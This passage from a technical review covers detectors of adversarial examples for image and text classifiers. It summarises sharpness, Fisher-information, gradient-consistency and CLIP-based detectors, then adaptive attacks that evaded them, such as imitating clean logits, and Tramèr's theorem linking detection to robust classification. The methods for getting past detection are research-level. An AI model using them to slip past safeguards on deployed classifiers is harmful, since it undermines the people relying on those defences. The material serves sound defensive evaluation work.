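*RTD-Guard* (2026) reports that TextFooler-adj also sharply weakened a detector based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. *RTD-Guard*'s own detector looks for words that seem to be replacements, and doesn't need access to the classifier. It had the best results in 11 of 12 combinations of texts and attacks, and stayed effective against TextFooler-adj. The stricter attack therefore leaves traces that a detector can find, though perhaps not in the loss surface.

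### Detectors based on Fisher information

Researchers have tested image detectors against a wider range of attacks than text detectors, including attacks that go far past the decision boundary. The image detector most similar to the sharpness detector, by Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, uses the eigenvalues of the Fisher information with respect to the input. They computed the 20 largest eigenvalues for each image and gave them to a random forest, a classifier made of many small decision trees. They trained the forest to separate adversarial images from both clean images and images with random noise, so that it wouldn't treat harmless noise as an attack.

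On MNIST, the detector's AUC was between 93% and 99% for five attacks. On CIFAR-10, it was between 94% and 99% for four of them, but only 80% for the fifth, a one-step gradient attack. The detector beat a combination of two earlier measures in nine of these ten tests.

Most of the 20 eigenvalues can't have contributed, because with ten classes at least eleven of them were zero apart from rounding errors.

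It is also unclear whether the forest relied on the loss being sharper around adversarial images. For the one-step attack on MNIST, the largest eigenvalue tended to be greater for adversarial images. But a random forest can also learn to flag unusually small eigenvalues, which an attack that ends with a very confident mistake should produce. The AUC of 99.4% for the repeated gradient attack on CIFAR-10 could therefore reflect either pattern.

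Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues did check what the eigenvalues measure. For 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared the largest eigenvalue with the smallest change that fooled the classifier. The smallest change fell roughly in a straight line as the *logarithm* of the eigenvalue rose. Confidence could produce this pattern by itself. If *m* is the margin and *s* its slope, then for a confident prediction

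$$\ln \lambda_{\max} \approx -m + 2\ln s, \qquad \text{distance to the boundary} \approx \frac{m}{s}$$

If the slope is the same for every image, the distance to the boundary and ln λ both depend only on the margin, and the distance falls linearly as ln λ rises. The plot is good evidence that eigenvalues track this distance for normal images, but it doesn't show that they track it better than confidence does.

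A detector trained on adversarial examples may fail against attacks it wasn't trained on. On MNIST, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues trained the forest on one attack and tested it on another, and the AUC stayed between 89% and 99%. They give no such results for CIFAR-10, and results on MNIST have often not held for harder images.

Martin and Elster tried three scores based on the Fisher information of the model's weights, none of which needs training on attacks. The simplest is the trace of the Fisher matrix. They attacked the classifiers with a ten-step gradient method that uses momentum.

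| Images | Accuracy under attack | AUC of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 52.5% | 92–94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 77–79% |
| Fruits-360 | 12.8% | 82–86% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Zheng and colleagues', because Martin and Elster included failed attacks among their adversarial examples. On MNIST, the classifier labelled about half of the attacked images correctly. But on CIFAR-10 nearly every attack succeeded and the AUC was even lower than on MNIST, so failed attacks can't explain the weak result there.

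Martin and Elster's attack on CIFAR-10 changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, or about 1.8/255. Walter and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 when they found that sharpness rises and then falls during an attack. The smaller limit may have kept Martin and Elster's adversarial images out of the flat region, which would explain why higher Fisher information still indicated an attack.

### Gradient consistency

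In *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and Patel (2022) looked for a trace specific to PGD and similar attacks. They assumed that a network is more nearly linear around an adversarial example than around a clean image. A linear function has a constant gradient, but it can still change quickly if that gradient is large.

The detector computes a feature called ARC (adversarial response characteristics). It runs six steps of a gradient attack on the incoming image, using the least likely class as its guess at the true label because attacks like PGD often make the true class the least likely. It computes the gradient of every logit at the starting point and after each step, then measures how closely each logit's seven gradients align. It keeps the logit with the most consistent gradients and summarises that logit's results in two numbers. The gradients align more closely on an adversarial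 image than on a clean one, because the steps continue the original attack instead of starting a new one.

Zhou and Patel trained a small classifier on these two numbers, using only 50 images and their attacked versions. The table gives its average detection rate over five attacks similar to PGD, when the detector is given the attack's size limit.

| Classifier | Limit 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | False positive rate |
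|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 35% | 80% | 0–1.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0% | 3% | 13% | 76% | 0–1.4% |
| Swin Transformer, ImageNet | 3% | 10% | 56% | 85% | 0.2–2% |

The detector works only for large changes. At a limit of 2/255, the attacks already cut ResNet-152's accuracy to zero, but the detector caught none of them. When the detector wasn't given the limit, its average detection rate over all four sizes was between 25% and 40%.

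These results come with far fewer false alarms than those of other detectors, although they look poor beside those detectors' AUCs. For the Swin Transformer with a limit of 16/255, the detection rate was 85% and the false positive rate was 0.2%. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 30% of alarms would be real, compared with 0.5% in the IMDB example. That estimate is very uncertain because Zhou and Patel tested only 512 ImageNet photographs, so a false positive rate of 0.2% means a single false alarm.

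The detector fails against attacks that minimise the change to an image. It flagged between 1.2% and 2.3% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, about the same as its false positive rate of 1.5% to 2.0% on clean images. Two other attacks of this kind evaded it equally well. These attacks stop near the decision boundary, where the detector should have the best chance of catching them.

Zhou and Patel expected this limitation and used it to identify the type of attack. Changing the attack's loss function or distance measure often removed most of the trace, so an alarm is evidence that the attacker used a particular method. An alarm can also help recover the original prediction. On the Swin Transformer, replacing the predicted label with the least likely one after each alarm raised accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 36.7%.

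The method is slow on ImageNet because each point requires a separate gradient for each of 1,000 classes. It also fails on adversarially trained networks, which are close to linear around clean images too.

### GradID's label and cut-offs

*GradID*, from December 2025, reports much higher detection rates. It builds on Zheng and colleagues' finding that adversarial inputs lie in sharp regions, and argues that this should confine their weight gradients to fewer dimensions. The detector keeps a reference set of gradients from clean images. It adds the new image's gradient to the set, re-estimates the set's intrinsic dimensionality from the distances between neighbouring gradients, and flags the image if the result is unusually low or high.

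On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every adversarial image from PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and at least 92.7% from three other attacks. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it caught 85% to 95%. Two details of the method make these figures much less impressive.

*GradID* defines the loss using an image's true label, and its algorithm for single images takes both the image and that label as input. In the experiments, an attacked image keeps the label of the original. A deployed detector doesn't have the true label, because the classifier is there to predict it.

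The true label gives the attack away. *GradID* uses gradients from the network's last layer, where

$$\nabla_W \ell(x, y) = (p - e_y)\,\phi^\top$$

*W* is the layer's weight matrix, *p* is the vector of probabilities, *e*ᵧ has a 1 for the label *y* and zeros elsewhere, and φ is the vector of features entering the layer. Suppose a two-class model is 99.75% confident in every prediction. For a correctly classified clean image, the entries of *p* − *e*ᵧ are 0.0025 and −0.0025. For an adversarial image whose gradient is computed with the true label, they are 0.9975 and −0.9975. If the two feature vectors have the same length, the adversarial gradient is about 400 times as long as the clean one and will stand out among clean gradients. If the predicted label were used instead, the two gradients would be equally long.

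Anyone who knows the true label can detect every successful attack by checking whether the prediction matches it. The only clean inputs this check would reject are the ones the classifier gets wrong. The experiment in *GradID* uses true labels, so its results can't show how well intrinsic dimensionality works when the label is unknown. Repeating the experiment with predicted labels would show this.

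The objection is weaker for *GradID*'s other experiment, which simulates federated learning, where several participants train a shared model, each on their own data. The detector examines a whole batch of gradients from each participant, and training data normally comes with labels. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the detector identified with over 95% accuracy which participants sent adversarial examples. But the simulation had only one honest participant and four attackers, each using a different attack.

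For CIFAR-10 and COCO, *GradID* measures the score on 1,000 clean images and sets the cut-offs at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so 20% of those images fall outside the range. The false positive rate on new clean images of the same kind should therefore also be about 20%, but *GradID* reports only detection rates. At that false positive rate, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 99.5% of alarms would be false even if the detector caught every attack.

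The comparison with other detectors doesn't help much. *GradID* lists ten competitors with far lower detection rates but omits their false positive rates, so we can't tell whether they raised false alarms as often. It attributes their figures to a 2019 paper, although several of the competitors date from 2022 or 2023. Its smaller experiments include a confidence-based detector, which Zheng and colleagues' did not, but it reports only that this baseline and one based on gradient length often failed to separate the groups. The sharpness detector isn't among the competitors.

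### Detectors that look only at the image

The detectors so far examine how the classifier responds to an input. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, instead look for signs of tampering in the image itself. They use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Their detector compares each image with ten descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the similarities into a single score. It learns the normal range of scores from 200 clean images and never uses the classifier under attack.

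The detector was tested on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with seven attacks on four classifiers. The table gives its AUC in percent for four of the attacks.

| Classifier | One-step gradient attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.6 | 99.7 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| ResNet34 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2 | 98.2 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
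| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8 | 95.4 | 62.8 | 63.5 |

The detector does much worse on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues attribute this to how the changes look. PGD and the one-step attack add something that resembles random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. The changes made by Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool follow the edges of objects in the image, so they blend in better. Krakover and colleagues found that the edges in the change matched the edges in the image more closely for these two attacks. The size of the change probably matters too, because both attacks look for the smallest change that works, while PGD could alter every pixel value by up to 8/255.

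They describe the method as needing no knowledge of attacks, but they chose the descriptions by hand, based on how well they did on a validation set. The choice matters a great deal, since the obvious description "A noisy image" was useless against every attack. Their results on a second set of photographs, published after CLIP, make it less likely that the method works only because CLIP saw the test images during training.

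*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also doesn't use the classifier under attack. It computes 51 statistics of each image, such as the share of fine detail and the directions of its edges, and trains a small classifier on them. When trained and tested on the same attack, this small classifier labelled 97.8% to 99.9% of images correctly in balanced tests, and at least 98.4% for Carlini-Wagner. Training on examples of the attack may explain why it did so much better on Carlini-Wagner than the CLIP detector.

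Yang and colleagues cite the sharpness detector without testing it, but they did test a related detector that measures how hard it is to change an image's label. Its AUC was lowest for Carlini-Wagner, at 88%, compared with 89% for PGD and 91% for the one-step attack, even though a detector of this kind should be especially good at catching minimal-change attacks like Carlini-Wagner. When they trained it on one attack and tested it on others, its average AUC fell to between 81% and 83%. The sharpness detector might lose accuracy in the same way, because Zheng and colleagues also tuned it on examples of the attack.

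Work on repairing adversarial examples supports the idea better. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack an adversarial image or sound recording a second time until its label changes, and take the new label to be the original one. This works well for minimal-change attacks made with full access to the model. They name attacks that end further from the boundary as a remaining difficulty. A second attack on those examples needs a larger change, and the nearest new label may be a third class instead of the original.

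## Tests against attackers who know the detector

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran adaptive attacks against ten early detectors and evaded all ten.

One of the ten, the detector that switches off random parts of the network, is closely related to the sharpness detector. It caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignored it, and it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. But they found that gradient descent had worked badly in that attack because their objective varied too much in size. With a better objective, 98% of their attacks succeeded.

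An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is badly designed, and the detection rate alone doesn't show which. This matters for three later detectors that share assumptions with the sharpness detector. Their designers all ran their own adaptive tests, but better attacks soon overturned the encouraging results reported for two of the detectors.

### Rejecting images with steep gradients

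Finlay and colleagues proposed a detector that rejects an image when the classifier's outputs change too steeply around it. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against attacks with and without a penalty for steepness.

| Images | Share rejected | Median L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | – |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.34 |
| Carlini-Wagner with a penalty for steepness | 22% | 0.81 |

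The three standard attacks all stopped once the classifier made a mistake, which probably left most images just across the decision boundary. The boundary attack uses only the predicted labels, not gradients, yet the detector caught all of its examples. This suggests that the loss rises steeply because of where an attack stops, not because of the method it uses to find the example.

With the penalty, 78% of the adversarial images passed. The detector had relied on a pattern common to existing attacks, which an attacker who knew about the detector could avoid. Avoiding it more than doubled the size of the typical change, from 0.31 to 0.81. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is an increase from about 1.4/255 to about 3.7/255 per value.

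The classifier seems to account for part of the extra change that attackers needed. Finlay and colleagues mainly study a way of training networks to have small gradients. Fooling their ordinary CIFAR-10 network took a median change of only 0.09, while fooling networks trained this way took 0.3 or more, so the detection experiment probably used one of those.

The 22% figure is also an upper limit on the detector's guaranteed performance. The evasive attack penalised the gradient of the loss, while the detector measures the related but different gradients of the outputs. An attack that targeted those gradients directly might well have evaded detection more often.

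### Measuring how logits shift under noise

The detector in *The Odds are Odd* assumes that an attack fits its change to one exact image. Random noise then partly undoes the change and moves the logits back towards the true class. Noise also moves the logits of a clean image, but not towards any class in particular.

The detector adds noise to the input many times. Write *y* for the predicted class, *i* for any other class, *z* for the logits and *u* for the noise. The score for class *i* is how much it gains on the predicted class, on average:

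$$D_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[z_i(x+u) - z_y(x+u)\right] - \left[z_i(x) - z_y(x)\right]$$

The detector adjusts each score for what is normal for that pair of classes, then rejects the input if any class gains more than its threshold.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) split the score into two parts to see what an attacker would have to do:

$$D_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u\left[z_i(x+u) - z_y(x+u)\right]}_{\text{instability under noise}} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{\text{confidence without noise}}$$

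The score is the predicted class's lead without noise minus its average lead with noise. The confidence part is large if the classifier strongly prefers the predicted class without noise, and the instability part is large if noise often changes the prediction to class *i*.

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimal-change attack | 0.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
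| High-confidence attack | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| High-confidence attack, adjusted to withstand noise | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Attack that imitates a clean image | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Examples from the minimal-change attack score high because noise reverses the model's prediction. Examples from the high-confidence attack keep their prediction under noise, but they also score high because the predicted class starts with a much larger lead, which noise can reduce. A single test can therefore catch both kinds, which is difficult with a score based on the loss.

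The detector worked well against attackers who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, it caught 99.1% of PGD examples for the best classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. For two smaller classifiers, it caught 95.0% and 93.8%. On five ImageNet classifiers it caught at least 99.6%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. It caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, though the false positive rate rose to 4.8%.

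The designers then attacked their own detector with a version of PGD that averages its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier's mistake would persist under noise. The detector still caught 71.4% of these examples for the best classifier, at a false positive rate of 4.5%, and a larger share for the other two classifiers.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that the attack did so poorly because it reduced the instability but still pushed the classifier's confidence to abnormal levels, as in the fourth row of the table. To pass the detector, an adversarial image has to be about as stable as a clean one, and the classifier can't be more confident about it. They therefore made adversarial images whose logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. These images fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of them.

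A stronger version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise, did worse, catching 10%. Each extra kind of noise is another chance to reject a clean image by mistake, so the thresholds have to be looser to keep the false positive rate the same. When Tramèr and colleagues made the resemblance hold under noise as well, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. Their attack used the same 8/255 limit at which the designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

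Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently broken the detector with a very similar attack. They averaged the logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise, and made adversarial images whose logits resembled those averages in both cases. They also tried to fix the detector by replacing its fixed rule with a small neural network that takes the same logits as input and can learn any pattern in them. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%, for one of the four noise levels they tried.

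| Detector | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack averaged over noise | Imitation attack | Attack aimed at the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | – |
| Neural network | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | – |
| Neural network retrained on imitations | – | – | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Neural network retrained for 25 rounds | – | – | 83.1% | 2.9% |

At the other noise levels, the imitation attack did at least as well against the original rule. The neural network was much better than the rule at catching the designers' own attack, so testing with only that attack would have made the network look like a clear improvement.

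The last two rows are the most discouraging for defenders. Retraining on imitations taught the network to recognise most of them, but an attack aimed at the retrained network evaded it almost every time. Hosseini and colleagues then repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the latest network and training it on the new adversarial examples. The final network recognised even more of the old imitations but was still almost useless against a new attack.

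They conclude that statistics of the logits cannot reveal adversarial examples, but results from one network and one dataset can't establish that in general. The experiments do show that the shift towards the true class comes from the way common attacks work, and that an image can be misclassified without it.

### Requiring stability and closeness together

The detector by Yu and colleagues sets two requirements that are meant to be hard for an attacker to meet together. The prediction must survive random noise, and a gradient attack must be able to change it in a few steps. In their measurements on ImageNet, an attacker who moved an image deeper into the wrong class to meet the first requirement tended to fail the second.

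On ImageNet, with a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught about 98% of adversarial examples from attackers who did not know about it when pixel values had changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.1, it caught 90% of PGD examples and 57% of Carlini-Wagner ones.

For their adaptive test, Yu and colleagues kept the limit of 0.1, which often produces visible distortion. They designed the attack to fool the classifier, withstand noise and stay a short step from other classes, all at once. They varied its learning rate, which controls how far each step moves. The table gives detection rates for the PGD version, all at a false positive rate of 20%.

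| Test | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability under noise | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Number of steps to a chosen class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Both, plus the number of steps to any other class | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

The faster attack nearly always passed the noise test but usually failed the step-count test, while the slower attack passed the step-count test more often and the noise test less often. Combining the tests prevented the attacker from picking the easier one. However, each test had to flag fewer inputs to keep the overall false alarm rate the same, so the combined detector caught fewer of the slow attacks than the noise test did alone.

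In the worst case on ImageNet, the combined detector caught 49% of adaptive attacks at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at a false positive rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, where Yu and colleagues advise against using it, it caught 37.4% and 18.7% at the same rates. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of adaptive attacks on ImageNet, so 49% looked like real progress, even though the operator would have to reject one in five unmodified photographs.

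Yu and colleagues chose their two conditions, stability under random noise and closeness to a decision boundary, because natural images satisfy both, yet they describe the conditions as mutually exclusive for an attacker. An image can satisfy both because a boundary can be close in the worst direction but far away in a random one. An ordinary photograph of a gibbon does so, and the geometry doesn't rule out an altered panda that the classifier labels "gibbon" and that also satisfies both. The detector works only if no such image lies within the attacker's limit, or if attackers can't find one.

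Tramèr and colleagues found such images. They suspected that the designers' attack had failed because it combined too many goals in one objective, so they used a simpler attack. It searched between the original image and one the classifier confidently mislabeled for an image that passed both tests. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with 0% of the images detected on either dataset. The attack stayed within the limits Yu and colleagues had set on the size of the change. The trade-off in the table therefore reflects the difficulty of the designers' objective at least as much as any real conflict between the conditions.

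Tramèr and colleagues' result applies to the detector as released. They think the detector would probably have worked better if it had counted the steps of standard PGD, but they leave open whether that would have made it more robust.

Tramèr and colleagues examined these two detectors and eleven other defenses, all from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the designers had tested their defenses against adaptive attacks, but all thirteen turned out weaker than claimed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand for each defense. That conclusion may no longer hold, because AI agents can now write, run and revise code on their own.

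### What this implies for the sharpness detector

Zheng and colleagues used four attacks on text, none of which takes their detector into account. Their explanation of why adversarial texts lie in steep regions assumes that the attack stops as soon as the label flips. Finlay and colleagues made a similar assumption about images, but it failed when they gave the attacker a reason to avoid steep regions.

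In one respect, the sharpness detector should be easier to evade than the two detectors that Tramèr and colleagues broke. One of those measures logits, which keep growing as the model becomes more certain, and the other rejects images that are too many steps from a decision boundary, so both can catch an attacker who makes the model too confident. The sharpness detector rejects an input only if the loss rises steeply, and around a very confident mistake the loss may barely rise at all. The attacker therefore doesn't have to limit the model's confidence while fooling it, because extra confidence also helps evade the detector.

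*The Odds are Odd* measured the distance from images to the nearest decision boundary, to check that its detector wasn't simply measuring how close they were to one. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for PGD examples. For that classifier, a detector that treats closeness to a boundary as suspicious would tend to rate clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones, even if the attacker made no effort to evade it.

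Zheng and colleagues could add a minimum sharpness threshold and reject inputs whose loss is suspiciously flat. That would catch the most confident mistakes, but the attacks on logits suggest that an attacker would likely respond by aiming for the sharpness typical of clean inputs, just as Hosseini and colleagues aimed for ordinary logits.

The results for images don't necessarily carry over to text. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but an attacker who swaps words has a limited list of synonyms and may not be able to reach a point with the sharpness needed to evade the detector. Whether they can has to be tested, and the tests against attackers unaware of the detector don't do that.

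Tramèr and colleagues expect that imitating another class's logits would probably fail against an adversarially trained classifier, and they leave open how strong the noise test would be on such a classifier. They also attacked a detector made of adversarially trained networks, one for each class, which remained partly effective under attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, their attacks reduced its accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Even 37% is lower than the accuracy adversarial training achieves without a detector. The detector's remaining resistance probably came from the robust networks inside it, a connection that a general proof makes precise.

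A convincing test of the sharpness detector would need an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it, so success against older attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. For text, the test should also record how many more words the attacker has to change, because the best remaining argument for detectors of this kind depends on that number.

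### The argument from cost

Defenders can reply that a detector is worth having if it makes attacks harder. Finlay and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where no code is unbreakable but breaking a good one takes enormous effort. Yu and colleagues likewise claim only that their detector makes attacks harder, not that it is unbeatable.

Evading a detector often requires larger changes to the input. The table compares the typical L2 size of the change when an attack must evade a detector and when it doesn't have to. The last row gives medians from Finlay and colleagues, and the other rows give averages from Carlini and Wagner.

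| Detector | Images | Change without evasion | Change with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Similarity to the features of training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
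| Steep gradients | CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 is the best evidence for the defenders. Carlini and Wagner considered that detector the only one of the ten they hadn't completely broken, and saw randomness as the most promising direction for future work.

A larger change matters only if people would notice it. On MNIST, the changes of 3.7 to 3.8 were starting to show. Carlini and Wagner describe the change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 as "entirely imperceptible", while Finlay and colleagues call a change of just 0.1 barely visible. Finlay and colleagues' judgement seems too strict for a change spread over the whole image, because each pixel value then changes on average by less than half the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are commonly limited to changing each pixel value by 8/255, which allows an L2 change of up to 1.7, about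 twice what the evasive attack on the gradient detector typically needed.

This also explains how Tramèr and colleagues reached detection rates of 0% without exceeding the designers' limits on how much an input may change. A minimal-change attack usually stays well below the limit, so an adaptive attacker can use the remaining change to evade the detector. If the limit is three times the change needed without a detector, a detector that doubles the necessary change offers little protection.

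Evasion can also take more computation. The first version of the attack on Yu and colleagues' detector needed several minutes per image because it repeatedly ran the detector's own slow search. Tramèr and colleagues then found a faster version. But the defender must also run the detector on every clean input, which takes about five seconds for an ImageNet photograph. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the defender spends about 83 minutes checking clean images for every adversarial one, far longer than the attacker spends making it. In cryptography, by contrast, using a code takes much less computation than breaking it.

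Much of the effort in attacking a detector goes into working out how to beat it, and only one person has to do that. Tramèr et al. and Hosseini et al. both released their code so that others could check the results. An attacker with no special skill can use that code to run an adaptive attack.

A defender can make such attacks harder by keeping the model's weights secret. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defenses, including the noise test from *The Odds are Odd*, against attackers who had no access to the weights. These attackers could query the defended model and train a copy on its outputs. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% over having no defense. Secrecy therefore doesn't make most of these defenses effective, although a defense that fails against an attacker with full access may still slow down one with less.

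A detector that forces attackers to make more changes may be more useful for text than for images. Each additional word swap risks changing the meaning or producing an awkward sentence, which a reader can notice more easily than a small shift in pixel values. If evading the sharpness detector took eight substitutions in a short review instead of three, many of the resulting texts might no longer pass as honest reviews. An adaptive test could measure how many substitutions evasion takes.

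## Why a reliable detector would imply a robust classifier

Anyone with a detector that caught every small adversarial change could use it to work out the correct labels. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size *e* can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size *e*/2. This classifier would take too much computation to run. The theorem is still useful for judging claims about detectors, because each claim implies a level of classifier robustness, for which researchers have much more reliable figures.

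### Counting errors when a classifier can refuse

The robust error of an ordinary classifier at distance *e* is the share of clean inputs for which it mislabels at least one input within that distance. A classifier with a detector attached has one more possible output, "reject". Tramèr defines the robust error of such a system *f* as

$$R^{e}_{\text{det}}(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \text{reject}\} \text{ for some } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \le e\right]$$

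where *x* is a clean input, *y* is its true label and *d* is the distance. The system has to accept the clean input and label it correctly, but it may reject altered versions. Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would have no errors.

Suppose a system mislabels 5 of 100 photographs and rejects another 4. For 11 more, some altered version within *e* passes the detector with a wrong label, so the robust error is 20%. The 11 photographs count even if no existing attack would find the altered versions.

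### The construction and its proof

The new classifier handles an incoming input *x̂* in three steps:

1. Run *f* on *x̂*. If *f* accepts it, return the label *f* gives.
2. If *f* rejects it, search every input within *e*/2 of *x̂* for one that *f* accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose *f* is robust at distance *e* on a clean input *x*, and an attacker has moved *x* by at most *e*/2 to *x̂*. If *f* accepts *x̂*, the label must be correct, because *x̂* is within *e* of *x*. If *f* rejects *x̂*, there is at least one accepted input for the search to find, because *f* accepts *x* and *x* is within *e*/2 of *x̂*.

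The search may come across a different accepted point *x′* first. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e$$

So *x′* is also within *e* of *x*, where *f* never accepts an input with a wrong label. Therefore *f* gives *x′* the label *y*. The new classifier is correct whenever *f* is robust, so its robust error at *e*/2 is no higher than that of *f* at *e*. Its accuracy on clean inputs is also at least as high as that of *f*, because it copies every label *f* gives.

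Suppose inputs are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and *e* = 2. The system labels points below 0.4 "cat", rejects those from 0.4 to 2.1, and labels those above 2.1 "dog". It is robust at 0, since no point within 2 gets the label "dog". If an attacker moves the cat to 0.9, the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from −0.1 to 1.9, where every accepted point is labelled "cat", and returns "cat". But if the attacker moves the cat to 1.5, which is further than *e*/2, the search runs from 0.5 to 2.5, where the only accepted points are labelled "dog", so the classifier returns "dog".

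Error-correcting codes work the same way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives adversarial patches as a case where it fails. A patch is a block of adjoining pixels that the attacker can change freely, and its size is the number of pixels in the block. Two small patches in opposite corners of a photograph don't add up to one patch of twice the size.

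### From a robust classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse by turning a classifier that is robust at *e*/2 into a detector. The detector rejects every input that has a point within *e*/2 that the classifier labels differently. Suppose the classifier on the line switches from "cat" to "dog" at 1.2. The detector then rejects everything from 0.2 to 2.2, so an attacker who starts at 0 has to move more than 2.2 to get an input accepted as "dog".

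If the detector accepts *x̂* under a wrong label, every point within *e*/2 of *x̂* has that label. The midpoint between *x* and *x̂* is one of those points, so the classifier isn't robust at *x*. This step works only if the midpoint exists. It does under L2 and L∞, but two texts that differ in three words have no text halfway between them.

The converse reduces accuracy on clean inputs, which the first theorem does not. The detector rejects clean inputs near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

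Certified defenses, which guarantee mathematically that no change within a given distance can succeed, closely fit the factor of two between detector and classifier distances. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For certain tasks, theorists have proved that any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have a high robust error at some distance *e*. By Tramèr's theorem, detectors for these tasks have the same limit at 2*e*, because a detector has to be robust at 2*e* to yield a classifier robust at *e*. Tramèr writes that the limit is at *e*/2, which doesn't match the theorem.

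### Checking fourteen published detectors

The theorem lets us check whether a detector's claimed robust accuracy at *e* is plausible by comparing it with the robust accuracy of the best existing classifier at *e*/2. If the detector's claimed accuracy is much higher, either its designers have made an unreported breakthrough in robust classification or the claim is wrong.

Most designers don't report robust error with a reject option, so Tramèr used a lower bound:

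$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary error})$$

The bound is conservative, because it counts an input twice if, say, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. An AUC alone isn't enough to calculate the bound, since it doesn't give the error rates at any particular threshold.

One detector for CIFAR-10 had a false positive rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks with an L2 size of up to 4.0, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. Their combined robust accuracy was therefore at least 56%, which implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy at that distance. The same designers also claimed robustness on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit,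 so an attacker can replace a 3 with a real 8.

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Feature squeezing, for example, implied 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet, where the best classifier had 54%. The detector by Yu and colleagues implied 7%, only narrowly above the 5% record it was compared with.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks. He treated those results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the designers may not have intended them that way. In those cases, the comparison shows how little one can learn about the worst case from a fixed attack, not that the designers made a false claim.

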